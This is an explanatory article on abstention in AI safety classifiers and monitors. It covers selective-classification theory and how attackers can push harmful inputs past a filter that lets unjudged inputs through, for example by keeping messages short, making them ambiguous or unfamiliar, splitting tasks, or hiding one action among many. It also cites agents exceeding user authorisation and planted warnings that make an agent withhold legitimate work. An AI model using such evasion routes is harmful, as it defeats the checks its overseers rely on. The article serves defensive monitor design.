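# Abstention in Safety Classifiers and How Attackers Can Exploit It

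## What it means for a safety classifier to decline to judge

A safety classifier is a model or set of rules that scores an input, output or action for harm. Operators of AI systems run these classifiers alongside the main model as a second safeguard, because a model's own training to refuse harmful requests fails easily. Many recent classifiers are language models that take a text and a written policy as input and return "safe" or "unsafe".

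A safety classifier abstains when it gives no verdict on an input. Some classifiers do this when a message is too short to mean much, has both an innocent and a harmful reading, or is unlike anything in the training data. The operator sets a rule beforehand for what happens to these inputs. If the rule lets them through, anyone who can produce them on purpose can bypass the classifier.

### From a score to a verdict

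A classifier can check a user's request before the model reads it, or the model's answer before the user sees it. When the model works as an agent that runs commands and edits files, a classifier can also check each action before it takes effect. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes Model Armor, a screening service that intercepts prompts on their way to the Gemini models and responses on their way back. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that stands in for human approval of actions in the company's coding agent. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's own prose, so a persuasive justification from the agent cannot sway the verdict.

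A monitor is a safety classifier plus the rules for what input it gets, when it runs and how its score is used. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) score each step of a conversation from 1 to 10 for suspicion. The operator picks a threshold, and the monitor raises a flag at the first message whose score reaches it. A lower threshold catches more harm but also stops more innocent traffic. Google Cloud's Model Armor offers the same control as a confidence level, and the *Model Armor overview* advises customers with persistent false positives to set it to High.

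At a given threshold, a classifier's recall is the share of harmful inputs that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. The table uses an invented batch of 1,100 inputs and applies rates that *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports for Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier from Meta.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 85 | 15 | 100 |
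| Benign | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

Recall here is 85% and the false-positive rate is 9%, but more than half of the flags are false alarms because only one in eleven requests is harmful. That proportion would be higher in real traffic, where harmful requests are much rarer. The rates also vary with the kind of harm. The same classifier flagged only 54% of prompt injections, which are hostile instructions planted in material that an agent reads, at a false-positive rate of 10%.

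AUC compares classifiers without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful input above a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Pramod and colleagues found that monitors had an AUC of 0.52 on prompt injections when asked to judge the content of a conversation, and 0.99 when asked to judge the agent's action instead.

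Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a classifier tends to flag benign items or miss harmful ones. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested general-purpose language models as content moderators. One model flagged 85% of benign items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while another flagged 10% of benign items and missed 54% of harmful ones.

### The third outcome

A classifier with a single threshold gives a verdict on every input, even when the score is very close to the threshold. The simplest way to let it abstain is to set two thresholds. The classifier then flags inputs that score above the upper one, clears those that score below the lower one, and gives no verdict on the rest. It can also abstain on inputs that are shorter than a minimum length or that a separate test identifies as unfamiliar. Abstention can also be unintended, as when a language model used as the classifier refuses to answer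 or returns output that the surrounding software cannot parse.

The system still has to do something with the input. Its default action is one of four:

- **Allow.** The input goes through. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a product that checks agents' actions against a policy. As shipped, it lets an action run when the checker gives no answer, after writing a marker to a log. The product's own documentation recommends refusal for any role whose policy the customer means to enforce, but a customer who leaves the setting alone gets the permissive one.
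- **Block.** The input stops. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter against leaks of confidential data through coding agents, blocks whenever its classifier takes longer than ten seconds or returns an unrecognised decision. The stated reason is that a leak is irreversible and a false alarm merely inconvenient.
- **Escalate.** The input goes to another judge, either a person or a more expensive model. Content moderation commonly works this way; Hu simply defines abstaining as sending the item to a human reviewer.
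- **Ask.** The system goes back to the person who made the request, for clarification or for permission.

Designers want abstention because errors cluster among the inputs on which a classifier is least confident, so setting those aside lowers the error rate on the rest. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that a guard for text and images, allowed to refer the least confident half of cases onward, cut its error on the half it kept from 17.2% to 5.5%, though the other half still had to be handled elsewhere. Hu found a gain for every model tested, but its size varied with how well confidence tracked error. Researchers call the share of inputs that get a verdict *coverage*, and the error rate among them *selective risk*.

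Another reason to let a classifier abstain is cost. In a cascade, the operator runs a cheap classifier on every input and an expensive one only on the hard inputs that the first passes on. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) compared the two costs for web traffic in *Escalate or Close*. If 5% of benign requests are sent for closer examination, the total cost of the examiner exceeds that of the fast model only when one examination costs more than twenty fast calls.

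Human attention is also limited. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts and, over time, stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. For much the same reason, Anthropic extended the classifier to most individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). In simulations of reviewer fatigue in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), an attacker who hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones succeeded 40% of the time when 88% of routine actions went to a reviewer. The same attack failed when 26% went to the reviewer.

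Low confidence may not identify the cases that people should review, though all this assumes it does. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a moderation model's confidence can be high on content that human raters disagree about. Satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language then get confident verdicts and never reach a human reviewer.

### Judged safe, declined, never examined

When an input gets through, the classifier may have scored it below the threshold, or it may have given no verdict and the system allowed the input by default. The input may also never have been sent to the classifier. These cases look the same from outside.

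Whether anyone can later tell a skipped text from a clean one depends on the records. Model Armor's filters for prompt injection and for harmful content have a limit of 10,000 tokens, a token being a word or part of one. According to Google Cloud's documentation, a filter that finds nothing returns NO_MATCH_FOUND for a text within the limit and EXECUTION_SKIPPED for a longer one. Google Cloud's technical reference also describes a field that records whether all, some or none of the filters ran. An earlier version of Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* warned that detection was less accurate beyond the limit, "but no error is returned", so a customer could easily have mistaken a badly screened document for a clean one.

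Inputs that never reach a classifier are common too, often by design. If Model Armor is unreachable or has an internal error, Google's platform skips the screening and processes the request anyway. Claude Code's auto mode runs file searches and edits inside the user's project without calling the classifier, on the reasoning that version control lets the user review the edits later. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested auto mode and found that many state-changing actions bypassed the classifier, according to *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

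The right repair depends on which failure occurred. If the classifier wrongly cleared an input, the operator needs a better classifier or a lower threshold. If it declined to judge, lowering the threshold may change nothing, and the operator has to examine the default action or whatever triggered the abstention. If the input never reached the classifier, the operator has to fix the routing, since improving the classifier won't help.

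Yang and colleagues found a case where refusals to judge looked like better detection. They took 24 recorded actions that exceeded what the user had authorised and resubmitted them to Claude Code's checker, first with its usual model and then with a stronger one. Misses fell from 10 to 1. But the stronger model had refused to judge any request that reached the checker's second, more careful stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. The drop in misses came from that default, not from better judgement. On 224 legitimate actions from another test, false blocks rose from 23 to 134. If Claude Code had instead allowed actions without a verdict, the same refusals would have let all 24 unauthorised actions through.

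### What an attacker gains by going unjudged

If a system allows inputs by default when its classifier abstains, an attacker benefits as much from an abstention as from a judgment that the input is safe. Operators therefore need to track the pass-through rate, which is the share of an attacker's inputs that get through for either reason. This rate can be high even when the classifier has excellent recall on the inputs it judges.

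How much turns on the default is clear from a model in which abstention helps the defender. Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025), in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, consider people who disguise themselves to win a favourable verdict. A person whose true features are *x* and who presents *z* instead receives

*f(z) · r(z) − γ · dist(z, x)*

Here *f(z)* is 1 for a favourable verdict and 0 otherwise, *r(z)* is 1 if the classifier gives a verdict and 0 if it abstains, and the last term is the cost of the disguise. Because the model multiplies *f* by *r*, the person gains nothing from an abstention. Alkarmi and colleagues prove that the option to abstain, used optimally, never leaves the operator worse off, and show that it can deter manipulation when disguise is costly enough.

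The worked example spreads true scores evenly from −2 to 2 and counts everyone below zero as unqualified. Suppose no one finds it worthwhile to raise their score by more than 1. Without abstention, everyone between −1 and 0 moves up to zero, so half of the unqualified get in. Now suppose the classifier abstains on scores within 0.5 of zero, which is the optimal width in this example when the operator counts an abstention as more than half as bad as an error. A person must now reach 0.5 to gain anything, which is worthwhile only for those who start above −0.5, so the share of the unqualified who get in falls to a quarter.

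If an abstention instead benefits the person as much as a favourable verdict, anyone who reaches −0.5 gets in. Those between −0.5 and 0 need no disguise, and those between −1.5 and −0.5 find one worthwhile, so three-quarters of the unqualified succeed. The classifier and its abstention rule are the same in both cases. Changing only the default outcome of an abstention raises the number of intruders from half as many as with no abstention to one and a half times as many.

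An attacker facing a permissive default therefore wants to know what makes a classifier decline. Short inputs carry too little evidence for a reliable score. Ambiguous inputs have both a harmless and a harmful reading, and the text does not settle which is right. Unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) inputs are of a kind that was rare or absent in the classifier's training data. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) calls abstention on unfamiliar inputs novelty rejection, as opposed to ambiguity rejection. A decomposition attack splits a harmful task into pieces that each look harmless, and these pieces can be both short and ambiguous.

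### How direct the evidence is

No published experiment appears to directly test this attack, in which an attacker steers inputs into the region that a safety classifier will not judge and the system lets unjudged inputs through. Much of the argument about it combines theory with tests of related failures.

The closest test is in *ConfGuard* (2026), which studies a monitor for AI agents that schedule industrial maintenance from sensor readings. An attacker with access to the sensors altered the readings to look unlike the monitor's reference data, which forced it to abstain on 96% of queries. Because the monitor escalates when it abstains, the agent made no wrong dispatches, but the maintenance planners had to handle the extra escalations. Such a surge also makes the attack easy for the operator to notice. If the monitor had allowed actions by default when it abstained, the same alteration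 would have made it ineffective for nearly every query, and planners would have seen no surge.

Research on image classifiers shows that attackers can change which inputs a classifier abstains on. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) attacked networks trained to reject inputs they were likely to get wrong. For one of them, small changes to the images raised the error rate among accepted inputs from 0.67% to 7.72%. That attack makes the classifier more confident in its mistakes, whereas an attacker would want to make it less confident if abstaining lets the input through. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) calls these over-confidence and under-confidence attacks. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, shows that an adversary can manipulate uncertainty signals to hide errors or deny people service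 while the model's accuracy stays high.

One likely reason for the gap is that research on robustness has long counted abstention as a success for the defender. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed a contest in which a model could abstain on every adversarial image without penalty, provided it reached 80% accuracy on clean ones. In *Playing it Safe*, Laidlaw (2019) assumed that abstaining is less harmful than a wrong answer in many safety-critical applications. Such tests would record a forced abstention as a good defence even for a monitor that allows what it does not judge, where abstention lets the attack through.

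Experiments closer to deployed monitors mostly don't measure whether attackers can get harmful inputs through by making a classifier abstain. Kisielewicz and colleagues ran an automated search against a fast model that screens web requests. Within 300 queries, the search got 43% of attacks from families new to the system past the model. The model classified those requests as benign, so the search exploited classification errors rather than the abstention rule. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) describes an attacker who does target abstention, but the attacker plants false warnings that make an agent withhold legitimate actions, so the harm is that work goes undone.

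## What the mathematics of abstention guarantees, and what it does not

The theory of abstention began with C. K. Chow, whose papers of 1957 and 1970 worked out when a recognition system should decline to classify an input. Later researchers extended his rule to neural networks, unequal penalties and inputs chosen by an attacker. Most of their results assume that each abstention carries a fixed, modest penalty and that the inputs in use resemble the training data. The first assumption fails for a monitor that allows the inputs it abstains on, and the second fails when an attacker chooses the inputs.

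Papers in this field often use "reject" to mean "abstain". A rejected input in these papers gets no verdict, and the system does not necessarily block it.

### Coverage, selective risk and the curve between them

Let *g(x)* be 1 if the classifier gives a verdict on an input *x* and 0 if it abstains. Let *ℓ* be the loss from the verdict, for instance 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. With E for the average over all inputs,

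*coverage = E[g(x)]*

*selective risk = E[ℓ · g(x)] / E[g(x)]*

If a classifier judges 800 of 1,000 inputs and gets 24 of them wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 3%. Selective risk excludes the other 200 inputs, whatever the system then does with them.

An operator can trade coverage, the share of inputs the classifier judges, for accuracy by changing the confidence threshold below which it abstains. The risk-coverage curve plots the selective risk, the error rate on the judged inputs, at each level of coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, measured points on this curve for a network that classifies small photographs into ten categories. The network's error rate was 6.5% when it classified every image. The rate fell to 4.9% at 96% coverage, 1.5% at 85% and 0.9% at 79%.

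They also gave a procedure that turns a target error rate into a threshold with a guarantee:

1. Take a fresh set of labelled examples and sort them by the classifier's confidence.
2. Try a threshold in the middle and count the errors among the examples above it.
3. Compute the highest true error rate that is still plausible given that count.
4. If this bound is below the target, lower the threshold to cover more inputs. Otherwise raise it. Repeat until the search has narrowed to one threshold.

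The procedure corrects for testing several thresholds, so the final bound holds with the probability the operator chose, 99.9% in these experiments. It works with any measure of confidence, but a measure that ranks errors badly reduces coverage more than necessary. On a harder task with 1,000 kinds of image, the network's top score gave 10% error at 60% coverage, while another measure gave more than 20%.

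An operator can state the goal in other ways: assign a fixed loss to each abstention, set a maximum selective risk and cover as much as possible, or set a minimum coverage and make as few errors as possible. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that all of these lead to the same kind of rule, in which the classifier abstains when the expected loss from its best verdict exceeds a threshold and may need to choose at random when the two are equal. A team that asks for 95% coverage has therefore implicitly assigned a loss to abstention, and that loss is the same for every input.

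### Chow's rule with unequal costs

For a safety classifier, a miss usually costs far more than a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability that an input is harmful, *M* the cost of a miss, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *c* the cost of an abstention. The expected costs are then

- *p · M* for allowing the input,
- *(1 − p) · F* for blocking it,
- *c* for abstaining.

Abstaining has a lower expected loss than allowing when *p* is above *c/M*, and a lower expected loss than blocking when *p* is below *1 − c/F*. The classifier should therefore abstain when *p* is between these two values. With *M* = 100, *F* = 1 and *c* = 0.2, that range is 0.002 to 0.8.

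The band exists only if its lower end is below its upper end, which requires *c* to be less than *MF/(M + F)*. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) gives this condition and both thresholds. In this example the limit is about 0.99, so an abstention penalty of 0.2 is well below this limit. When both errors have a penalty of 1, the rule simplifies to the one in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), which is to abstain when *p* is between *c* and *1 − c*, or between 0.2 and 0.8 here. Raising the penalty for a miss from 1 to 100 lowers the lower threshold from 0.2 to 0.002 and leaves the upper threshold at 0.8.

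The low threshold is hard to apply. The classifier only has to place *p* on the correct side of each threshold, but at the lower one that means distinguishing a 0.001 probability of harm from 0.003. Suppose it estimates *p* at 0.001 for an input whose true value is 0.01. The system allows the input, at an expected loss of 1, when abstaining would have kept the loss to 0.2.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues found the rule does poorly when the probability estimates are far off, and that they proposed using a separate threshold for each class. Another response is to train a second model to decide when to abstain. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms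 for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces this approach to Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, who argued that confidence thresholds are generally suboptimal unless the classifier is already the best possible one.

### The cost of an abstention that lets the input through

A loss of 0.2 for abstaining makes sense if the input then goes to someone who can resolve it at that loss. If the system instead allows every input on which the classifier abstains, abstaining has the same expected loss as allowing the input, *p · M*. At *p* = 0.5, that is 50 instead of 0.2.

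| Probability of harm | Cost of allowing | Cost of blocking | Assumed cost of abstaining | Chow's rule | True cost of abstaining if the default is to allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.2 | Allow | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.2 | Abstain | 1 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Abstain | 50 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Block | 90 |

At even odds, blocking would have had an expected loss of 0.5, so the system's loss is a hundred times what it needs to be. In effect, the system no longer abstains, because it allows everything below 0.8 and blocks everything above. An operator who assigned the same losses to errors but could not abstain would set a single threshold where allowing and blocking have equal expected loss, at 1/101, or about 0.01. The threshold has moved from 0.01 to 0.8 because the design assigns a low loss to abstention, while the deployed system allows inputs by default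 when it abstains.

Blocking by default distorts the rule in the other direction. The system then blocks everything above 0.002, including many inputs that are almost certainly harmless, and the expected loss on each of those is nearly 1 instead of 0.2. This hurts users considerably but gives an attacker no advantage.

The value of *c* is more realistic when the input goes to a reviewer, but it must then include the reviewer's mistakes as well as their time. A reviewer who misses 5% of harmful inputs adds *p* × 0.05 × 100 to the cost. At *p* = 0.5 the total is 2.7, more than five times the cost of blocking. Mao describes a wider problem in which a model hands inputs to one or more experts, each with a cost that can depend on the input and its true label. Abstention is the special case with one expert and a constant cost. A permissive default is also a kind of expert, but it calls every input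 safe, so its cost varies greatly with the true label.

### Why the guarantees depend on where the inputs come from

The threshold procedure of Geifman and El-Yaniv assumes that the labelled examples and the later inputs are independent draws from one distribution. Without that assumption, the error count in the sample gives no guarantee about errors in use. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that return a set of plausible labels rather than one, needs a slightly weaker condition called exchangeability, which means that reordering the data does not change its probability. According to Rabanser, a shift in the data can make a classifier abstain too often or give verdicts on inputs unlike its training data. An attacker can exploit either failure if the system allows inputs by default when the classifier abstains.

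Coverage and selective risk are averages over inputs, but an attacker can choose which inputs to send. Consider a classifier with 79% coverage and 0.9% selective risk. An attacker who finds one harmful input that it judges safe can send that input repeatedly, and the selective risk on the attacker's traffic is then 100%. Another attacker may send only inputs from the 21% on which the classifier abstains. Coverage of that traffic is zero, and selective risk is undefined because its denominator is zero.

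An attack may barely change the operator's overall statistics. Suppose 100 requests in 100,000 come from an attacker, the classifier abstains on all of them, and its coverage of ordinary traffic is 95%. Overall coverage falls to 94.9% and selective risk does not change.

### PQ learning: guarantees against inputs that an attacker picks

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, study what can be guaranteed about a classifier when the test inputs are arbitrary. Most research on adversarial inputs covers small alterations to ordinary ones, but spammers often use cruder tricks, such as laying a large coloured rectangle over an explicit image. In the paper's framework, PQ learning, *P* is the distribution of ordinary inputs and *Q* is any distribution the attacker picks. The learner receives labelled examples from *P* and unlabelled ones from *Q*. It returns a classifier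 *h* and a set *S* of inputs on which *h* gives verdicts.

The guarantee concerns the sum of two rates:

*(share of P outside S) + (share of Q inside S that h gets wrong) ≤ ε*

This must hold with probability at least *1 − δ*, where the user picks both *ε* and *δ*. The condition limits abstentions on ordinary traffic and errors on the attacker's traffic. Unlike selective risk, this error rate is a share of all the attacker's inputs, so abstaining on all of them brings it to zero.

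No comparable limit exists for abstentions on *Q*, because an attacker can always send inputs about which the training data reveal nothing. Goldwasser and colleagues prove only a relative one:

*abstentions on Q ≤ abstentions on P + TV(P, Q)*

TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to the same set of inputs. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The bound holds because one can produce a draw from *Q* by taking a draw from *P* and replacing it with probability TV(*P*, *Q*). If the classifier abstains on the result, either it would have abstained on the original draw or the original draw was replaced. With 1% abstentions on ordinary traffic and a distance of 0.95, the bound allows abstention on 96% of the attacker's inputs, and at a distance of 1 it allows abstention on all of them.

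A second inequality covers attackers who stay closer to ordinary traffic. If no input is more than *Λ* times as common in the attacker's traffic *Q* as in ordinary traffic *P*, the abstention rate on *Q* is at most *Λ* times the rate on *P*. With *Λ* = 5 and a 1% abstention rate on ordinary traffic, the classifier abstains on at most 5% of the attacker's traffic.

This protection disappears when the classifier also abstains often on ordinary traffic. Suppose it gives no verdict on a fifth of everyday messages. If an attacker sends only messages of that kind, in their everyday proportions, each one appears five times as often in the attacker's traffic as in ordinary traffic. The bound is then five times 20%, or 100%, and the classifier does abstain on every message the attacker sends, even though nothing in the attack needs to look unusual.

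#### How Rejectron works

Rejectron, the algorithm that Goldwasser and colleagues propose, looks for inputs on which the training data leave the answer open:

1. Train a classifier *h* on the labelled examples in the usual way. At first, let it judge everything.
2. Search for another classifier of the same type that agrees with *h* on every training example but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs that *h* still judges.
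3. If the disagreement covers more than a share *ε* of the test inputs, abstain from now on wherever the two classifiers disagree, and go back to step 2.
4. If no such classifier exists, stop.

Each round removes more than a fraction *ε* of the test inputs, so the algorithm stops within *1/ε* rounds. The search in step 2 is ordinary training on an artificial dataset. The training examples in it keep the labels that *h* gives them and are weighted very heavily, while the test inputs get the opposite of the labels *h* gives them.

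The guarantee on errors follows from the stopping rule. The theory assumes that some classifier of the chosen type labels everything correctly. That perfect classifier agrees with *h* on the training data, so if *h* were wrong on more than a share *ε* of the test inputs, the search would find a classifier that disagrees with *h* at least as much, and the algorithm would continue. Abstentions on ordinary traffic stay rare because Rejectron never abstains on a training example, and new ordinary inputs resemble the training examples. A version of the result holds even against an attacker who picks the test inputs knowing *h*, the training data and the algorithm.

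The numerical bounds are loose. They depend on the number of examples *n* and on the VC dimension *d*, a measure of how flexible a type of classifier is, and they shrink roughly as the square root of *d/n*. For *d* = 10, a million training examples, a million test inputs and *δ* = 0.01, the theorem limits abstentions on ordinary traffic to about 3.4% and errors on the attacker's inputs to about 6.8%. Modern language models are far more flexible, which makes the bounds weaker for the same number of examples. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the square-root rate in this framework. Their experiments are small. On handwritten letters, a simple variant trained on lower-case letters abstained mostly on capitals and on the attacker's inputs.

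Two conditions limit the use of Rejectron in a live monitor. Rejectron needs a batch of test inputs before it decides where to abstain, but a monitor must act on each request as it arrives. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running an offensive-image detector daily and sending the images it abstains on for inspection, which assumes that someone inspects them. The theory also assumes that each input has one correct label, determined by the input alone. A message with both a harmless and a harmful reading has no such label, and neither does a fragment whose harm depends on the other fragments.

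#### Putting a price on each abstention

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, return to Chow's approach and charge a fixed price *α* for each abstention, with an error costing 1. Their algorithm considers every classifier that fits the training data and picks the abstentions that minimise the loss in the worst case among them. The expected loss is then at most

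*α · TV(P, Q) + (a term that shrinks roughly as d/n)*

The second term shrinks faster than the bound for PQ learning, and nearly matches what a learner could achieve with no attacker. When an attacker replaces a tenth of the test inputs, the loss from abstaining is at most a tenth of *α*, the same as if the learner had known which inputs to abstain on.

This is a strong result for a system in which *α* is small for every input. But under a permissive default, abstaining on a harmful input is as bad as missing it, so *α* is 1. If the attacker's inputs also do not overlap with ordinary ones, the bound is at least 1, so even a system that lets every attack through satisfies it.

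### The pass-through rate

An operator can measure the missing quantity directly. Let *s* be the share of an attacker's inputs that the classifier judges safe, *a* the share on which it abstains, and *q* the chance that the system lets an abstained input through. The pass-through rate is

*s + a · q*

Suppose a classifier judges 2% of an attacker's inputs safe, abstains on 90% and flags 8%. The table gives the pass-through rate under three defaults. It also gives the chance that at least one of ten inputs gets through, assuming for simplicity that the outcomes are independent.

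| What happens to abstained inputs | Pass-through rate | At least one of ten gets through |
|---|---|---|
| All pass (*q* = 1) | 0.02 + 0.9 = 0.92 | Almost certain |
| A tenth pass (*q* = 0.1) | 0.02 + 0.09 = 0.11 | 69% |
| None pass (*q* = 0) | 0.02 | 18% |

The classifier is the same in every row. Its PQ-learning error rate is 2%, which would look excellent if reported alone. Its selective risk on the attack is 20%, because it wrongly clears 2 of every 10 harmful inputs it judges. Readers cannot tell from either number whether 2% or 92% of the attack succeeds.

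By the same formula, changing the default can lower the pass-through rate more than improving the classifier. Under the permissive default, a better classifier that halved the share judged safe, from 2% to 1%, would lower the rate only from 0.92 to 0.91. Letting only a tenth of abstained inputs pass would lower it from 0.92 to 0.11 with the same classifier.

With *q* = 1, every input on which the classifier abstains gets through, so abstention cannot reduce the pass-through rate. It makes no difference to inputs the classifier would otherwise have judged safe, and it lets through those it would have flagged. Widening the abstention band may still lower the selective risk, so an operator who tunes the classifier by that measure alone can weaken the monitor while its reported accuracy rises.

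### When abstaining on an attack counts as success

Laidlaw gives a self-driving car as an example of a system that abstention protects. If the car detects an object it cannot identify, it can avoid the object, stop or hand control to a person. A medical model can likewise recommend further tests. These systems take the dangerous step only after a confident answer, so an attacker who forces an abstention fails to cause the wrong action. A filter with a permissive default is the opposite case, because the request goes ahead unless the filter flags it.

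Much of the theory is about the first kind of system. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) define two error rates for a binary classifier. The nominal error is the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier misclassifies or abstains on. The adversarial error is the share of altered inputs that it misclassifies. They prove that enlarging the abstention region while keeping the decision boundary fixed raises the nominal error and lowers the adversarial error, wherever the region lies. At the extreme, a classifier that always abstains has a nominal error of 100% and an adversarial error of zero.

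The proof relies on how the definitions count an abstention. Enlarging the abstention region turns some correct verdicts on ordinary inputs into abstentions, which count as errors, and some wrong verdicts on altered inputs into abstentions, which do not. Al Makdah and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions are possible. If a filter allows the inputs it abstains on, an abstention on a harmless input does no damage, but an abstention on a harmful one is a miss. Enlarging the region then reduces false alarms and increases misses, as raising the threshold would, and a classifier that always abstains stops no attacks.

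*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives a different reason for penalising abstentions. If a car's recogniser abstains on a speed-limit sign because of a barely visible mark, someone has to intervene. The paper defines a *total robust loss*, which is the average, over all test images, of the highest loss an attacker can cause with an alteration up to a fixed size. The loss is 1 if the classifier labels the altered image wrongly. If it abstains, the loss is a penalty between 0 and 1 that never increases with the size of the alteration.

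How well a defence scores can depend heavily on which abstentions are penalised. CCAT, an earlier method, trains a network to become less confident the more an image is altered. On handwritten digits, its total robust loss was 0.168 when only abstentions on unaltered images were penalised. The loss rose to 0.926 when the penalty also covered images altered by up to a twentieth of the attacker's limit, and to 1.000, the worst possible value, when it covered alterations up to a tenth. A method that Chen and colleagues propose, which abstains when small changes to an image would change its classification, scored about 0.04 in all of these tests. Its best scores on colour photographs were much worse, at 0.380 for house numbers and 0.429 for CIFAR-10, a set of animals and vehicles.

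CCAT also illustrates that coverage of ordinary inputs is a poor predictor of coverage under attack. It abstained on fewer than 2% of unaltered digits, but for 99.3% of the test images, some change of at most 0.02 in brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, was enough to make it abstain. A filter that behaved this way and let inputs through whenever it abstained would judge nearly all ordinary traffic, but an attacker could get almost any input past it by making it abstain.

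The sliding charge suits a road-sign classifier, because a heavily altered sign may be impossible to read, and abstaining is then the best available response. It does not suit a permissive filter, because a harmful message does the same damage however much the attacker has altered it. For such a filter, an evaluator can set the charge to 1 for every abstention on a harmful input, so that the measure counts every way the attacker gets through. If the filter blocks by default, abstaining on a harmful input carries no charge, and only abstentions on harmless inputs are charged.

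## Short inputs and minimum-length rules

A short input gives a classifier little evidence, so chance has more influence on its score. Some services therefore set a minimum length and return no verdict on anything shorter. This keeps them from using unreliable scores, but if the system allows text that has no verdict, anyone can avoid the classifier by keeping each input below the minimum.

### Why short inputs produce more errors

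Suppose a classifier gives every token a harm score and flags a text when the average exceeds 0.5. On benign text, the token scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If they are independent and follow a normal distribution, the average of *n* scores has a standard deviation of *1/√n*, so

*false-alarm rate = P(Z > 0.5 · √n)*

where *Z* is a standard normal variable.

| Tokens | Standard deviation of the average | False-alarm rate |
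|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 31% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 16% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 2.3% |
| 64 | 0.125 | 0.003% |

Out of a million benign messages, the classifier would wrongly flag about 159,000 if each had four tokens, but only about 32 if each had 64. This is a good reason for a minimum length, since few users would tolerate a filter that blocked one in six short messages.

Real token scores are correlated because neighbouring words share a topic and style, so an unusual but harmless text tends to raise many scores together. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.1, the false-alarm rate is 19% at 4 tokens, 10% at 16 and 7% at 64, and it stays above about 6% however long the text is. Operators should therefore measure error rates at each length on real traffic before they pick a minimum length.

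Long texts also help because they contain more clues. Masrour (2025), in *Why does Pangram have a minimum word count?*, gives the example of "delve", which was nearly 15 times as common in AI writing as in human writing in data from Pangram, a company that detects AI-written text. Yet a person could easily have written any one instance of the word.

A clue of the same strength would justify even less confidence that a request is harmful, because harmful requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and a word is 15 times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones, a request containing that word has a 1.5% chance of being harmful. Two independent clues of this strength raise the chance to 18% and three raise it to 77%, but a four-word request may have room for only one.

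A minimum length prevents false alarms on short texts by withholding every verdict on them, including the correct ones. Suppose the token scores of harmful text have a mean of 1 and the threshold is 0.5. The classifier then catches 84% of harmful four-token messages. If the operator sets a minimum of 16 tokens and lets shorter messages through, the classifier catches none of them.

The operator could instead raise the threshold for short texts. The thresholds in this table keep the false-alarm rate at 2.3% for every length.

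| Tokens | Threshold | Recall | Recall with a 16-token minimum and a permissive default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 16% | 0% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 50% | 0% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 98% | 98% |
| 64 | 0.25 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The minimum-length rule would let through every harmful four-token message. With the higher threshold, the classifier catches half of them, but it also wrongly flags 2.3% of benign four-token messages, none of which the rule would flag.

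### What services return below the minimum

The clearest published minimums come from companies that detect AI-written text. Their tools don't judge whether a text is harmful, but short texts cause the same problems for them as for safety classifiers. The limits below come from Masrour's article, Grammarly's *AI Detection API (Beta)*, Deep AI Detector's *Migrate from Copyleaks*, Turnitin's *File requirements for an AI writing report*, Copyleaks' *Three scan types* and a help page from Winston AI.

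| Service | Minimum | What a shorter text gets |
|---|---|---|
| Grammarly | 30 words | A completed request with an empty score |
| Pangram | 50 words | No prediction |
| Deep AI Detector | 80 words | An error reporting insufficient text |
| Turnitin | 300 words | Two grey dashes in place of a score |
| Copyleaks | 350 characters | No AI score, though the plagiarism scan still runs |
| Winston AI | 500 characters | No scan |

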